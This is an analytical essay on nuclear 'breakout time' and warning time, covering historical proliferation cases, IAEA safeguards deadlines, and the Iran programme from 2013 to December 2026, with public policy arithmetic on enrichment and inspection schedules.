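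The Israeli case also shows that an estimate can be badly wrong when it relies on what a state admits to having. In 1977, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues sorted countries by how soon they could build a bomb. As Sagan recounts, they put Israel among the states with a reactor but no separated plutonium, and estimated that such states would need four years.

India set off a nuclear device in 1974 and called it a peaceful explosion. Levite and Dalton believe that it did not decide to manufacture weapons until the late 1980s or early 1990s. If so, it had passed two of the possible end points, material and a device, more than a decade before the decision that supposedly starts the interval. The device may have had little value as a weapon. According to Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?*, it yielded perhaps 2 to 4 kilotons, and Indian scientists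 thought another test was technically necessary before the country adopted nuclear weapons. India tested again in 1998, but Hymans says it still needed at least a year's work before it could credibly claim a force usable in an emergency.

South Africa took the steps in the opposite order, preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert before it had produced any highly enriched uranium. When the Soviet Union and the United States discovered the preparations in 1977, an analyst looking only at material would have concluded that South Africa was still some way from a bomb. The test site was much better evidence of what it wanted. Under pressure from both powers, South Africa held no test, but it went on to build its six weapons in secret.

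Pakistan reportedly began making nuclear weapons in the early 1990s but kept the fissile cores, the warheads and the delivery vehicles apart. If the interval ends when a weapon is complete, a state that stores its components separately can spend years within hours or days of that point while its neighbours treat it as nuclear-armed.

Japan has had fissile material within reach for about half a century and has not built a weapon. In 1977, Wohlstetter's team listed it among nine countries with full access to enough fissile material for a weapon, and thought each could build and test one within a year. The others were West Germany, South Africa, Belgium, Taiwan, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada and Sweden. Only South Africa went on to build a bomb. Among advanced industrial countries, at least, a breakout time close to zero has been a poor predictor of proliferation.

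### Criticisms and replies

Results like these support Sagan's doubts about any single measure of latency. He wrote that pregnancy takes nearly every woman about nine months, but that states starting with the same technology can take very different lengths of time to build a bomb. The usual defence of breakout time accepts this and claims only that the measure makes it easy to compare scenarios. Nephew also thought that the one-bomb definition oversimplified matters, but he still found breakout timelines "usefully quantitative" for this reason. A negotiator can use breakout time to compare two drafts of an agreement with Iran even if the measure does not also work for Japan.

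This reply also partly answers Vaez's complaint that breakout time is estimated rather than measured, and that experts reach different answers from the same data. Some errors cancel when two proposals are compared. If each IR-1 does 0.75 SWU a year instead of 1, every estimate based on IR-1s rises by a third, but the ratio between the proposals stays the same. However, the American government promised a minimum of one year, and whether that promise held did depend on the output of each machine. The defence therefore works better for comparing agreements than for claiming that one of them meets a fixed minimum.

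Hymans rejects the end point itself and argues for keeping the first test as the dividing line, supplemented by analysis of why particular states might or might not test. In 1993, American intelligence thought it more likely than not that North Korea had one or two nuclear weapons, because it believed the country had the plutonium. By 2002 the CIA was presenting this to Congress as a settled assessment. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, was asked whether North Korea had made weapons or only the material for them, and replied, "What's the difference?" Two years later North Korea tested a device that probably yielded less than a kiloton. Hymans took this result as proof that it had not been a nuclear-weapon state.

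A test is a good dividing line for a historian, but it comes too late for a government that wants to prevent the bomb. Some states, such as South Africa, also never test, and the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design. Hymans quotes Wohlstetter's opposing view that a state within days or hours of being able to use a nuclear explosive has nuclear weapons in any sense that matters. The North Korean case does show the danger of treating enough material for a bomb as a finished bomb. But a defender can still treat breakout time as a lower bound, since North Korea took longer than the material alone suggested.

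Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association worries that governments that concentrate on breakout time may come to think that a state is bound to build a bomb and that they must stop it before it has the material. That belief could lead them to attack, which might persuade the state that it needs a bomb. Vaez points out that by 2015 Iran's breakout time had been under six months for four years, and Iran had not dashed for a bomb. Both are right that a short breakout time is weak evidence of intent, but a treaty can limit centrifuges and kilograms of nuclear material more easily than it can limit intent. Davenport herself calls the limits that lengthened Iran's breakout time a critical part of the 2015 deal.

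Another objection is that a longer breakout time may make little difference. Vaez, who supported negotiation, and FPRI, which opposed the emerging deal, came close to agreeing on this. Vaez thought it hardly mattered whether Iran needed 6, 12 or 24 months, because the United States could launch air strikes within days. FPRI thought a few weeks would be enough to destroy whatever bombs could destroy. Albright, whom FPRI quotes, answers that a longer breakout time leaves room for diplomacy, while a short one leaves military force as the only possible response. FPRI doubted that anyone could talk Iran out of a dash once it had begun, and suggested that the certainty of a quick attack might be a better deterrent. Nobody has tested either belief against an actual Iranian dash. If Albright is right, the extra months are worth having, and a lower bound is a sensible way to compare how many months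 each agreement would provide.

The defence is weakest where it depends on outsiders knowing what the state owns, because even an estimate that assumes perfect machines is a lower bound only if the inventory is complete. FPRI reports that Heinonen, the former IAEA official, warned that Iran might have thousands of undeclared IR-2m centrifuges or the parts to assemble them. At 4 SWU a year each, one thousand of these would have nearly doubled the capacity that the 2015 deal allowed. If Iran had been able to use them from the first day of a dash, the 12-month estimate would have fallen to a little over six months.

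## From breakout time to warning time

Even a correct estimate of breakout time overstates how long other governments have to act, because they cannot start until they know about the attempt. Warning time is the breakout time that remains after they detect and confirm the attempt. If a state needs six months to produce the material for a bomb, and its opponents take two months to detect the attempt and another month to confirm it, they have three months of warning. Three months may be plenty of time for an air strike but far too little for sanctions.

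### The warning inequality

The relationship has four terms:

- B is the breakout time, from the start of the attempt until the state has one SQ of weapons-grade material.
- D is the detection time, from the same start until somebody outside the state notices a sign of the attempt.
- C is the confirmation time, from that first sign until governments are sure enough to act on it.
- R is the response time, from then until their response has stopped the attempt.

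Warning time is then

W = B − (D + C)

and it is useful only if it is longer than the response takes:

W > R, or B > D + C + R.

Ploughshares' *Breakout*, an explainer on the Iran talks, makes the same argument in words: breakout time should be long enough for others to detect the effort and still organise a strong response. When the inequality fails, a state gets its capability before anyone can stop it, which is breakout in Henderson's technical sense.

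R covers everything from the first meeting to the moment the measure takes effect, so slow government decisions use up warning time just as slow inspections do. Part of the delay may be legal. Air University's *Re-evaluating Decision Timelines and the 'Imminent Threat' Standard*, a research question from US Air Force planners, asks whether the traditional test for pre-emptive self-defence still works. That test relies on visible military mobilisation, which a state a few weeks from a bomb may never undertake.

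The inequality also quantifies Albright's argument that a longer breakout time leaves time for diplomacy. If detection and confirmation take a month each, a 12-month breakout time leaves ten months, enough for a sanctions campaign that takes eight, while a three-month breakout time leaves only one month.

B and D have to be measured from the same moment, which is easy to get wrong. If an analyst counts breakout time from the first enrichment to weapons grade, and a spy learns of the plan four months before that, D is minus four months and the warning time can be longer than the breakout time. Something similar happened with South Africa, where the Soviet Union and the United States discovered a test site before the country had made any highly enriched uranium. Governments cannot count on detecting a plan this early.

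They could also choose a later end point, since a state with the material still has to build a device. But the uranium for one bomb, cast as metal, would fill only about a litre and a half. While the uranium is in the centrifuges, they know which building to inspect or bomb. After it leaves, they may have to find it first, which could add more time to R than weaponization adds to B.

### Danger signals

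The idea behind the inequality dates from the first year after Hiroshima. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control atomic energy. They answered in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* after Acheson and the consultants' chairman, David Lilienthal. One of their criteria for any adequate plan was that it provide "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" of steps that did or might indicate the beginning of atomic warfare, early enough for other nations, alone or together, to take appropriate action. This criterion already covers detection, confirmation and response, though the consultants attached no numbers to them.

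Barnard and colleagues began by assuming that inspectors would supply the warning signals, but concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not do so. Peaceful and military work on uranium follow the same course for much of the way, so an inspector in a national plant would mostly see activity that fitted either purpose. They cite an estimate that guarding a single diffusion plant, the kind that then enriched uranium for bombs, would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They doubted that good scientists would want a job of auditing and looking for bad faith. An inspector also could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle he had never heard of. For reactors that made plutonium, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that no system of inspection could give reasonable security against diversion to weapons.

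Their remedy was to change what would count as a signal. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium, the enrichment plants and the plutonium, and national governments would keep only activities that could not easily lead to a bomb. No government would legally have an enrichment plant, so nobody would have to work out what a government intended to do with one. Seizing one of the authority's plants would be "a clear signal of warlike intent". In terms of the inequality, the plan would have cut confirmation time to almost nothing.

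The response the consultants had in mind also differed from the one in later arguments about Iran. The authority would spread its plants among countries, so that if one nation seized the plants on its territory, others could take over theirs and arm as well. R was therefore roughly the time needed to build a bomb. If the plants were equally good, the others would always finish later than the aggressor, by the time they took to notice the seizure and decide to respond. The plan could not have prevented the first bomb in this way, but it could have kept one nation from having a long monopoly. The consultants promised security against surprise attack.

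The United States took a version of the proposal to the United Nations as the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Over the following decades, national plants under international inspection became the norm, although the consultants had thought that arrangement hopeless.

### Timely warning

Albert Wohlstetter made that point in the 1970s, when several countries were planning to extract plutonium from spent fuel and use it in their reactors. He worried less about slow inspectors than about short breakout times. In 1976 he estimated that a state with separated plutonium compounds could turn them into metal in no more than a week, in a facility costing about $1.4 million. It could hold the plutonium legally while it worked on the rest of the bomb. He thought such a state could be closer to exploding a plutonium bomb than the United States had been in the spring of 1947, when the American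 bombs were in pieces and there were no trained teams to assemble them.

An inspector checking for diversion in such a country would correctly report none. Wohlstetter concluded that effective safeguards had to include timely warning, and that no inspection could provide it for material a few days or hours from use in a bomb. The inequality supports his conclusion. If B is already smaller than C + R, even instant detection is too late, and the only remedy is to keep the state further from the bomb.

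Congress wrote the principle into law in March 1978, in a new section 131 of the Atomic Energy Act. The section covers nuclear material that the United States has exported or that other countries have made with American exports. Owners may need American consent to reprocess this material or to transfer the resulting plutonium. Before the United States consents to reprocessing in a plant that was not already handling power-reactor fuel by 1978, or to a transfer of more than 500 grams of the plutonium to a non-weapon state, the Secretaries of Energy and State must judge that consent will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would get "timely warning" of a diversion, "well in advance" of when the state could turn the material into an explosive device.

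The interval in the law runs until a country has a device, so it is longer than the usual breakout time. The law gives no figure for "well in advance". It also does not apply to a country that enriches its own uranium in its own centrifuges, so the best-known legal test of warning time played little part in the argument over Iran.

*U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (Greenberg, 2019) describes how later administrations weakened the test. John Glenn, one of the law's main sponsors, had told the Senate that no part of the bill mattered more for preventing proliferation than this test. The Carter administration considered each reprocessing request separately, but the Reagan administration began giving consent in advance for decades at a time, first to Sweden and Norway for reprocessing in Britain and France, and then in 1987 to Japan for reprocessing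 on its own territory.

The Japanese agreement started an argument about what warning depends on. Leonard Weiss, an adviser to Glenn, held that the test was essentially technical. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, did not go quite that far but considered a technical assessment of conversion time crucial. The administration counted several factors, including Japan's industrial capabilities, the safeguards on its plants, and political and trade indicators. Greenberg objects that if timely warning merely reflected the general political outlook, Congress would have had no reason to list it separately from proliferation risk.

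Weiss and Greenberg have the stronger argument. Japan's reliability made a diversion unlikely, but it would not have lengthened the warning if one had happened. Political evidence can help with detection, since a change of government or a hostile speech may alert people before any plutonium moves. But it is weak support for a thirty-year promise. The accounting office said in 1988 that nobody could be confident that a partner's technical abilities, the conversion times, the safeguards and the partner's relations with the United States would all stay favourable for that long.

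The Senate nevertheless defeated a resolution against the agreement by 53 votes to 30. An agreement with Euratom, the European nuclear community, went further in the mid-1990s by authorising reprocessing for thirty years at any facility the Europeans chose. Greenberg, who wants to restore the original reading, concedes that a court would almost certainly side with the government after Congress let the policy stand for so many years.

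### The IAEA's deadlines

According to Greenberg, the IAEA describes its task as timely detection, meaning that it should discover a diversion within the conversion time of the material. It does not promise timely warning. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives the resulting deadlines, which the agency used to decide how often inspectors should visit. The deadlines depend on whether the material is "direct use", meaning that a state could make a bomb from it without further enrichment or irradiation in a reactor, and on whether it is still in highly radioactive spent fuel. The conversion times in the table are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions.

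| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same in unirradiated compounds, mixed fuel or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent, or thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The glossary calls for detection times that correspond approximately to conversion times, but meeting these goals does not guarantee any warning. If a state took plutonium metal just after an inspection, inspectors who found out a month later would have met their goal, but the state could have finished its bomb components about three weeks before they found out. For spent fuel and low-enriched uranium, the detection time equals the longest conversion time, so the guaranteed warning is zero at best. The 2001 edition allows longer detection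 times for states in which the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

Besides assuming a fully prepared state in its figures, the IAEA cautiously leaves out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device. It also counts on deterrence, since a state that risks early discovery may never try to build a device, but the agency admits that nobody can really quantify this effect.

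For low-enriched uranium, however, the conversion time can be much too long, because it is the same for every state, however many centrifuges the state has. By the formula for separative work, turning uranium at 19.75 per cent into one SQ takes about 520 SWU. At the 130 SWU a day that Lincy and Milhollin calculated for Iran in 2025, this would take four days. Making metal components would add one to three weeks, for a total of less than a month, compared with the IAEA's minimum of three months and its detection goal of a year. For a state with large enrichment plants, a breakout calculation is the better guide to how often inspectors should visit.

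The agency has since moved in that direction. The 2022 glossary defines detection time as the time available to detect a step on a state's path to a bomb, for example from the diversion until the path's end. It also describes safeguards plans for individual states. These plans take account of each state's nuclear plants and set a required probability of detecting a diversion within a given period.

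### A seven-day dash

A short breakout time shows most clearly how much the interval between visits matters. Suppose that a dash takes 7 days, that inspectors come every 30 days, and that they always recognise a dash when they see one. If the dash starts at a random point in the cycle, the probability that a visit falls within it is 7/30, or about 23 per cent. If confirmation takes 3 days, only a visit in the first 4 days gives any warning, and the probability falls to 4/30, or 13 per cent. If the response takes another 2 days, only a visit in the first 2 days helps, and the probability falls to 7 per cent.

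In general, with T days between visits, the chance of a useful warning is

(B − C − R) / T

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one.

But a state that knows the schedule would start just after the inspectors left, rather than at random, and would finish with 23 days to spare and no risk. To be certain of a useful warning against such a state, the inspectors must come at least every B − C − R days, which is every 2 days in the example with a response.

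The next table omits the response but still includes the three days for confirmation. "Guaranteed warning" is the warning time if the state starts at the worst moment for the inspectors.

| Dash | Monitoring | Chance of some warning, random start | Guaranteed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Every 30 days | 13% | None |
| 7 days | Every 7 days | 57% | None |
| 7 days | Daily | 100% | 3 days |
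| 7 days | Continuous | 100% | 4 days |
| 30 days | Every 30 days | 90% | None |
| 12 months | Every 30 days | 100% | 11 months |

The 30-day row is close to Henderson's 2021 estimate for the Washington Institute that a plant with a capacity of 6,000 SWU a year, starting from uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent, could make one SQ a month. A monthly visit would very probably detect such a breakout, but perhaps only on its last day.

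Continuous monitoring makes detection certain and gives four days of warning instead of none. Daily visits do nearly as well, and Iran accepted them in the interim agreement of 2013, according to Ploughshares. Neither makes the dash longer, so a response that takes a week would fail even if inspectors detected the dash in its first minute. With a 12-month breakout time, replacing monthly visits with continuous monitoring increases the warning only from 11 months to 12. Close monitoring therefore makes the most difference when breakout time is only slightly longer than the time needed for confirmation and response together.

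For monitoring to count as continuous, the data must be both recorded and received continuously. If a camera films all day but inspectors collect its recordings once a month, it gives the same warning as a monthly visit. The IAEA can receive the data remotely, but only where the state permits this.

Unpredictable visits are a cheaper improvement. If inspectors arrive at random, on average once every 30 days, the state gains nothing by waiting for them to leave, because there is always about a one in eight chance that they will return within the crucial first four days. Those odds might deter a government that feared war, though a desperate one might accept them.

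All of this assumes that inspectors never miss anything. In 2001 the IAEA planned its checks of material accounts for a detection probability of either 90 per cent or 20 per cent, depending on how thorough a check it wanted. At those rates, the 13 per cent in the example becomes 12 per cent or less than 3 per cent.

### Signals with innocent explanations

Confirmation takes time because inspectors find irregularities in honest plants too. Uranium sticks to pipes, scales drift and clerks make mistakes. The 2001 glossary sets the usual false-alarm rate for the statistical tests at 5 per cent or less. At 5 per cent, an honest plant tested once a month has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If one month in a thousand involved a real diversion and the test caught nine diversions in ten, fewer than one alarm in fifty would be real. A government that bombed a plant at the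 first alarm would nearly always be responding to a false one.

Some signals are harder to dismiss. The IAEA's list of possible anomalies begins with refusing or restricting inspectors' access, and includes broken or missing seals, tampering with IAEA equipment and a discrepancy of one SQ or more. The 2022 edition lists obstructing inspectors among the ways a state might conceal a diversion.

Governments have good reason to treat an expulsion of inspectors as a warning in itself. It happens in public, so governments detect it at once and nobody disputes that it took place. It also removes the people who could have confirmed any other warning sign. If a state expels inspectors and begins a seven-day dash the same day, governments that act on the expulsion have all seven days to respond, while those that wait for an inspector's finding will still be waiting when the dash ends, and probably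 long afterward.

The objection is that a state may expel inspectors without building a bomb. It may be protesting against sanctions or bargaining for their removal, or it may believe that inspectors' reports help its enemies choose targets. Iran told the IAEA in 2026 that monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat. This claim served Iran's interests, but it also had some basis after the bombing of its plants. A state may even create this ambiguity deliberately. Levite and Dalton describe states that seek the political benefits of being close to a bomb while staying within the letter of their safeguards agreements. Such a state produces worrying signs for years, most of which do not mean that a dash has begun.

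Governments can partly escape the dilemma by not saving their whole response for the moment of certainty. They can demand access, draft sanctions and move aircraft while analysts are still arguing, because they can reverse all of these steps if the explanation turns out to be innocent. If R consists of preparation, P, and action, A, the requirement becomes

B > D + (the longer of C and P) + A.

Suppose governments detect a 30-day dash after 5 days, then need 10 days to confirm it, 12 to prepare a response and 5 to act. If they take these steps one after another, they finish on day 32, which is too late. If they confirm and prepare at the same time, they finish on day 22. Preparing early is also risky, because a state that sees aircraft arriving may decide to speed up its dash.

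Governments could also agree beforehand that certain acts will bring a response whatever the motive, as the consultants of 1946 intended for the seizure of a plant. An agreement could treat the expulsion of inspectors the same way. A government with nothing to hide would then have a strong reason to let them stay, and others could respond to an expulsion without first establishing its motive. The arrangement works only if governments will carry out the threatened response and the response can succeed. North Korea's announcement in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT left little to detect or confirm, but nothing other governments did in the next three years prevented its first nuclear test.

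## How the measure performed in the Iran case, 2013 to 2026

Officials have published breakout estimates for Iran for more than a decade, and until June 2025 inspectors could check most of the uranium and many of the centrifuges on which the estimates were based. Iran never attempted a breakout, so nobody knows whether other governments would have detected one in time. But researchers can still examine how closely the estimates followed Iran's capacity and what governments did when breakout time became short.

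### The deal and its collapse

At the United Nations in September 2012, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew a red line across a cartoon of a bomb. He said Iran could have enough uranium enriched to 20 per cent by mid-2013 that it would then need only months, possibly weeks, to make the material for a first bomb. Iran kept enriching, but it converted some of the product to oxide, which centrifuges cannot process, and kept its stock of 20 per cent gas below that amount. A public limit expressed in kilograms may have influenced Iran's decision.

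In November 2013 Iran reached an interim agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent and began diluting or converting its 20 per cent uranium in return for limited sanctions relief. The full agreement followed in July 2015 and took effect in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had removed centrifuges and given up most of its enriched uranium.

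Many of the deal's critics accepted that it would lengthen breakout time but objected that the effect would not last. President Obama conceded in a radio interview in April 2015 that breakout times would have shrunk almost to zero by about the deal's thirteenth year. When President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, he cited the expiry dates of the deal's limits, according to Lawfare, along with weak inspection and the lack of any terms on the armed groups Iran supports abroad. The IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the main limits, so breakout time was still roughly as long as the negotiators had wanted.

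Iran stayed within the limits for another year and began to exceed them in July 2019. In January 2021 it resumed enriching to 20 per cent. It then ended the additional monitoring it had accepted under the deal, including the IAEA's surveillance of the workshops that made centrifuge parts. In April, days after sabotage at Natanz, it began enriching to 60 per cent.

### The published estimates

The table lists the main estimates and what each one measured. The two intelligence estimates come from *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a May 2026 Reuters story citing anonymous sources and carried by Mahoning Matters.

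| Date | Who | Estimate | Time to what |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | John Kerry, US Secretary of State | About 2 months | Material for one bomb |
| April 2015 | The White House, before the deal | 2 to 3 months | Material for one bomb |
| April 2015 | The White House, under the deal | At least 1 year | Material for one bomb |
| June 2020 | Arms Control Association | 3 to 6 months | Material for one bomb |
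| January 2021 | Antony Blinken, at his confirmation hearing | 3 to 4 months | Material for one bomb |
| March 2022 | State Department official | As little as 1 week | Material for one bomb |
| February 2023 | Colin Kahl, Pentagon policy chief | About 12 days | Material for one bomb |
| July 2024 | Blinken, as Secretary of State | 1 to 2 weeks | Material for one bomb |
| May 2025 | US Defense Intelligence Agency | Probably less than 1 week | Material for one bomb |
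| 2025 | Lincy and Milhollin | About 1 week | Material for five bombs |
| Before June 2025 | US intelligence agencies | 3 to 6 months | Finished bomb |
| After June 2025, unchanged in May 2026 | US intelligence agencies | 9 months to 1 year | Finished bomb |

Kahl told Congress that Iran's breakout time had fallen from about twelve months when the United States left the deal to about twelve days. Breakout time indisputably fell, and anyone reading the IAEA's quarterly reports could have followed the decline as it happened.

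The estimates became less informative once they had fallen to a few days. Between the official estimates of March 2022 and February 2023, Iran's stock of 60 per cent uranium grew from roughly 33 kilograms to 88, but the published breakout time also rose, from "as little as" one week to about twelve days. It rose because the first official gave a minimum and Kahl, in the later estimate, gave a round number, not because Iran had become slower. When breakout time is this short, such differences in wording change the published figure more than growth in the stock does.

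Breakout time also could not reflect how many bombs Iran could make, because it is an estimate for only one. Iran needed about 49 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium for a quick first bomb. It had nearly twice that amount by early 2023 and nine times that amount by June 2025. An analyst who followed only the official breakout time would have seen it fall from twelve days to less than a week, while Iran went from having material for one or two bombs to having enough for a small arsenal.

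The last two rows estimate the time Iran would need to make a finished bomb, while most of the others estimate the time to obtain the material alone. Reading them as one series would wrongly suggest that bombing lengthened Iran's breakout time from a week to a year. After the bombing, the estimate for a finished bomb rose by about six months, from 3–6 months to 9–12 months. The 2015 deal had lengthened the time to obtain the material alone by nine or ten months.

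### Agreement about time, disagreement about intent

In early 2025, American and Israeli estimates of how soon Iran could have a bomb were fairly close, but their assessments of whether it was trying to build one differed widely.

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that US intelligence agencies still assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the Supreme Leader, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Mahoning Matters notes that the IAEA also dates the end of Iran's warhead work to 2003, while Israel and some experts contend that Iran secretly preserved key parts of it.

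When he announced Israel's attack on 13 June, Netanyahu said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken unprecedented steps to turn it into weapons. He said that Iran, if not stopped, could have a weapon within a year, perhaps within a few months. This was compatible with the American estimate of three to six months, but the American agencies did not share his view that Iran had begun turning the uranium into weapons.

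Trump publicly dismissed Gabbard's testimony a few days later. Gabbard then said, in June, that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to finish the assembly. This did not strictly contradict her March statement, which was about what Iran was doing rather than what it could do, although many people took it as a reversal.

The same ambiguity affects the word "threshold". Levite and Dalton quote Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, as saying that enriching to 60 per cent makes a country in essence a threshold nuclear weapon state. Their own test is three to six months, and the intelligence estimate put Iran exactly in that range before the June strikes and outside it afterwards. Being inside or outside that range does not show what Iran's leaders intended. But some Iranians spoke openly about how close the country was. Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic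 energy organisation, said on television in February 2024 that Iran had passed all the thresholds of nuclear science, and compared this to having made a car's engine and gearbox separately.

### June 2025

Israel bombed Iran for twelve days from 13 June, and on 22 June American bombers struck Natanz and Fordow while a US submarine fired cruise missiles at the nuclear complex at Isfahan. No government produced evidence that Iran had started enriching to weapons grade. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said during the war that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. If Israel had detected anything, it was work on the weapon itself, which breakout time does not cover. Israel has not published enough for outsiders to judge.

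Iran's short breakout time is better understood as a standing reason for war than as the trigger for Israel's attack in June 2025. Iran had been within weeks of a bomb's worth of material since early 2022, and for more than three years nobody bombed its enrichment plants. By June 2025, an attack probably looked both more urgent and more likely to succeed. Israeli strikes the previous October had damaged Iran's air defences, the stock of 60 per cent uranium had grown several times over, and Trump's deadline for a new agreement had just passed. The day before the attack, the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations.

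Assessments of the damage differed from the start. A leaked preliminary report from the Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at a few months. The White House's *Iran’s Nuclear Facilities Have Been Obliterated* (2025) called such suggestions "fake news". In September, Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reported that, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, the strikes had left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the three sites.

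These judgements conflict less than they seem to. The centrifuges at the known plants could be useless while the enriched uranium survived, and a state that has already done most of the enrichment needs few centrifuges to finish. The later intelligence estimate of nine months to a year is consistent with both.

### The war of 2026

Inspectors regained some access after the June war. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that they had inspected many of the facilities the attacks had not hit. Iran still kept them out of the bombed ones. In February 2026 the United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva, with Grossi advising on verification.

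On 28 February, eleven days after those talks, the United States and Israel attacked again. The opening strikes killed Khamenei and other senior officials, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that American leaders variously said the strikes were needed to set back the nuclear programme or to pre-empt an Iranian missile attack.

There was again no detected dash, and this time the official estimate was not particularly short either. American intelligence had put Iran nine months to a year from a bomb since the previous summer. Trump later gave a much shorter figure, saying in September that Iran had been weeks away from a nuclear weapon before the American strikes (Benari 2026, *Trump*, Israel National News). That does not match the agencies' estimate for the eve of either the 2025 or the 2026 attack, though it is close to the published times for producing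 the material for a weapon.

After two months of war, the intelligence estimate had not changed. Mahoning Matters gives two explanations. First, American attacks had concentrated on conventional forces, the leadership and the arms industry, although Israel hit several nuclear targets, including a uranium-processing plant in late March. Second, few major nuclear targets that could be readily and safely destroyed remained after June 2025. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear programme, said that as far as anyone knew the country still had all its nuclear material, probably in places too deep for American bombs to reach. Officials had considered sending ground troops into the tunnels at Isfahan to retrieve it.

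Some effects of the war would not appear in a breakout estimate. Rubio argued that destroying Iran's air defences had reduced the threat because Iran would find it harder to protect its nuclear sites during a dash. If he is right, the war helped the defenders by shortening the time a response would take, even though it did not change breakout time. Albright said that "knowledge can't be bombed" but that know-how could be destroyed, and he thought Israel's killing of nuclear scientists had made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb.

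The war also removed Ali Khamenei. American analysts had based their confidence that Iran was not building a bomb partly on what he had or had not authorised. His son and successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, has inherited the uranium and has a stronger argument for using it, and the earlier assessments of his father are not much of a guide to what he intends.

### What happens to the estimate without inspectors

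The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that the IAEA had routine access to Iran's centrifuges and nuclear material for 23 years. It carried out hundreds of inspections a year, with more than 1,000 person-days of work. This gave it what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of the location and quantity of declared material. Seals and cameras maintain the record between visits. Once the record breaks, inspectors have to find and measure the material again.

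The IAEA lost its continuous record of the bombed sites in June 2025. On 27 February 2026, the day before the second war began, it reported that it could not provide any information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium (quoted by PBS). In March the IAEA (2026) told its board that it could give no assurance that Iran had not diverted material from the affected sites. By then it had stopped all inspections in Iran because of the fighting. In June the IAEA (2026) reported a routine inspection at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, the first since February, and none at any other declared facility.

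The figure of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which appears in nearly every account of the programme, is an estimate for the day the bombing began. The agency believes that about half of this stock was in the tunnels at Isfahan. Its old planning goal was to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by December 2026 it had been unable to check the stock for nearly eighteen months.

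The centrifuges are even harder to account for. The IAEA had been unable to follow Iran's production of centrifuge parts since February 2021, so before the bombing nobody outside Iran could say how many centrifuges Iran had made but not installed. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, the day the attack began. Diplomats have told Reuters they think the plant is in the tunnel network there. The IAEA says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

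The next table shows how much these gaps matter. It uses the same method as the earlier estimates, for one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium, and assumes a hidden plant with cascades (linked groups) of 174 IR-2m centrifuges, each doing 4 SWU a year. It leaves out the time to retrieve the uranium and set up the machines.

| Working centrifuges | Starting from 60% uranium | Starting from 3.67% uranium | Starting from natural uranium |
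|---|---|---|---|
| Declared plants before June 2025 | Half a day | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Ten hidden cascades | 3 days | 3 months | 9 months |
| One hidden cascade | 1 month | Almost 3 years | Almost 8 years |
| None | Depends on building a plant | Depends on building a plant | Depends on building a plant |

Inspectors cannot currently rule out any of the last three rows. A single figure for Iran's breakout time, whether three days or several years, now depends mainly on which row and column its author believes to be correct.

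The time Iran would need to make a first bomb depends little on how much of its 60 per cent enriched uranium survived. If the strikes buried or dispersed eight-ninths of it, the remaining ninth would still be enough for one bomb, and the time would be the same as with the whole stock. An analyst would learn much more from knowing whether Iran can reach any of the uranium and whether it has one working cascade. Digging out a tunnel entrance is hard to hide from satellites, but a cascade running in a building that nobody suspects may give no sign.

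The loss of inspectors also means that a longer breakout time is not necessarily safer. Before June 2025, when the calculated time was one week, inspectors were often in the plant, but none are there now to detect a dash calculated to take a month. By the inequality in the previous section, governments get less warning from a month-long dash they detect after five weeks than from a week-long dash they detect on the second day.

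### The position in December 2026

The fighting has largely subsided without a settlement. The two sides agreed a truce on 7 April and signed a memorandum in June, but talks have stalled, the United States is blockading Iranian ports, and Iran is disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. In November Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in an interview that Iran would not send "a single atom" of enriched uranium abroad (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, 2026). He thereby ruled out the most obvious way of removing the stock from the breakout calculation.

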